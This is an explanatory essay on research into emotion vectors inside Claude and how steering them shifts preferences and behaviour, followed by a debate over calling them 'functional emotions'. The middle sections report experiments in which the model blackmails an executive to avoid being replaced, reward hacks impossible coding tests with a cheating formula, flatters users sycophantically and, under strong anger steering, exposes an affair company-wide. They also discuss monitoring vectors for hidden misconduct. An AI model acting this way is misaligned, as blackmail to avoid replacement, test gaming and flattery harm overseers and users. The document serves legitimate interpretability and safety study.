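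For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the descriptions in one group. "Blissful" raised the Elo ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its contests against a rival would win about 77% of them after steering with "blissful" and about 15% after steering with "hostile". The researchers tested 35 vectors this way. The more closely a vector's readings had matched Claude's preferences in the first test, the more steering with it shifted those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85.

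Most of this seems to come from valence. How well a vector predicted preferences correlated at 0.76 with how pleasant the emotion is, so the experiment provides little evidence about bliss as distinct from joy or contentment. The vectors predicted preferences in every layer the researchers examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

Steering may have changed Claude's preferences partly by making it misread the activities, rather than by making it like them more. The researchers added vectors at a strength of 0.5, meaning half the average length of the residual stream. At a strength of 0.3, when asked to describe defrauding elderly people, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer was about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The researchers note that strong steering can confuse the model.

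### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on harmful behaviour used much weaker steering, with a strength of at most 0.1. In one experiment, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not resort to blackmail.

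In the other experiment, Claude had to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Claude could say so, or it could *reward hack*, meaning satisfy the tests without doing the task. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any honest solution. The numbers in each test list rose in equal steps, so a formula could give the right totals for those lists, but it would give wrong totals for many others.

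The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" raised | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" lowered | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" raised | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" lowered | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model reward hacked about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from the "desperate" vector, and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. Both rates come from steered models, so the fourteen-fold difference overstates the change from normal behaviour.

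Raising the "happy" or "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion or an arbitrary change to the network isn't enough to cause it. Lowering "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Raising "angry" increased blackmail at lower strengths. At higher strengths, the model told the entire company about the affair and lost its leverage, so the rate of blackmail fell without the model's behaviour improving.

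The reward hacking results are the strongest evidence that the vectors affect more than vocabulary. In the list task, raising the "desperate" vector led the model to choose the formula that cheats, though its reasoning looked calm and methodical. Lowering the "calm" vector also led it to cheat, but with outbursts in capital letters.

The "desperate" vector may still represent more than an emotion. In one of the published stories used to make it, a man keeps approaching a woman although his lawyer has warned him that he will be arrested. In another, a researcher about to lose his project sends copies of his work to his personal email. If many of the stories show people taking extreme measures, the vector will include that behaviour as well as the feeling, and raising it should make cheating more likely. A version made from stories about desperate people who follow the rules would help separate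 the feeling from the behaviour.

Steering also can't show how much the vector affects Claude's behavior when nobody changes it. The researchers therefore compared six versions of the blackmail scenario, running each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings even before Claude began to reason. But there were only six versions, and they may differ in other ways that affect blackmail. Lowering "desperate" reduced blackmail to zero, but this method subtracts a fixed amount of the vector from the residual stream, which may do more than cancel the desperation already there.

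The vectors also influenced sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Raising "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while lowering them made it harsher. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predict the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence. Raising "loving" made it tell the user that their art connects past, present and future.

Sun and colleagues found that steering along the arousal axis changed how often Llama and Qwen models refuse requests or flatter users. Their proposed explanation, which Choi and Weber describe, is that words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the emotional map, so moving a model away from that part makes those words less likely. The "loving" vector could work similarly, by making blunt words less likely without changing Claude's judgement about the paintings. This explanation fits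 sycophancy better than the list task, where steering changed the solution but had little visible effect on the tone.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, since a high "desperate" reading might warn of misconduct that the model's text doesn't reveal. Such a monitor would have to handle false alarms, because in the blackmail scenario the "desperate" vector also responded strongly when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. The researchers advise against simply training a model not to show negative emotions, because it might learn to conceal them while keeping the underlying representations.

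### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for human-like expression and behaviour but not for feelings. They also list differences from human emotion: Claude has no body, the same vectors represent every character's emotions, and the vectors' activations change from token to token.

The assistant that users talk to is itself a character that the model produces, so whatever the model uses to represent characters also affects what the assistant does. For this reason, the researchers reject the idea that the emotion representations are unimportant because they are "just" character simulation. In its summary of the work, Anthropic goes further and argues that people who refuse to describe the model in human terms may miss important behaviour, because a word like "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects.

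Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, object to the name in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They base their objection on what emotions do, rather than on whether Claude has a body or consciousness. They argue that emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise how a person thinks and acts in response.

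Goldenberg and Gross consider the interpretation partly supported, but they object to treating one consistent vector as evidence of one emotional state. Brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think the vectors represent the meaning of emotion concepts rather than the states those concepts describe.

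The consistency may be weaker evidence about Claude than has been assumed, because averaging 1,200 stories gives one direction per emotion however much the individual stories differ. Averaging brain scans would also give one pattern per emotion. A fairer comparison would measure how much Claude's activations vary around each vector. The stories also include different reactions to the same event, because each topic appears with all 171 emotions. In one story, a cancelled surprise party leaves the character calm, while other stories on that topic depict anger or relief.

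Goldenberg and Gross think the definition leaves out most of what makes an emotion functional, which is the reorganisation it causes. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, where each pass through the network has a fixed structure and an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other information in the context.

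A fixed structure doesn't rule out all such changes. How much an attention head draws on each earlier token depends on what the residual stream contains, so adding an "afraid" vector could shift attention toward threats. A model that writes out its reasoning can also reach a decision sooner by writing less. The blackmail experiment hints at this, since strong anger led the model to abandon a plan and act impulsively. But Sofroniew and colleagues observed this in the model's text and mainly measured its behaviour, so their results don't establish the kind of reorganisation that Goldenberg and Gross have in mind.

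Duration is harder to settle by experiment, because the two sides disagree about whether it matters. Goldenberg and Gross require an emotion to persist through an episode of behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such persistence, but suspect that the requirement may be inappropriate for a network that can look up earlier text at any time. Goldenberg and Gross accept that emotions can exist in something other than a single body, such as a crowd whose shared attention narrows and whose decisions speed up when it faces a threat. They would also accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion representations caused lasting changes across several kinds of processing.
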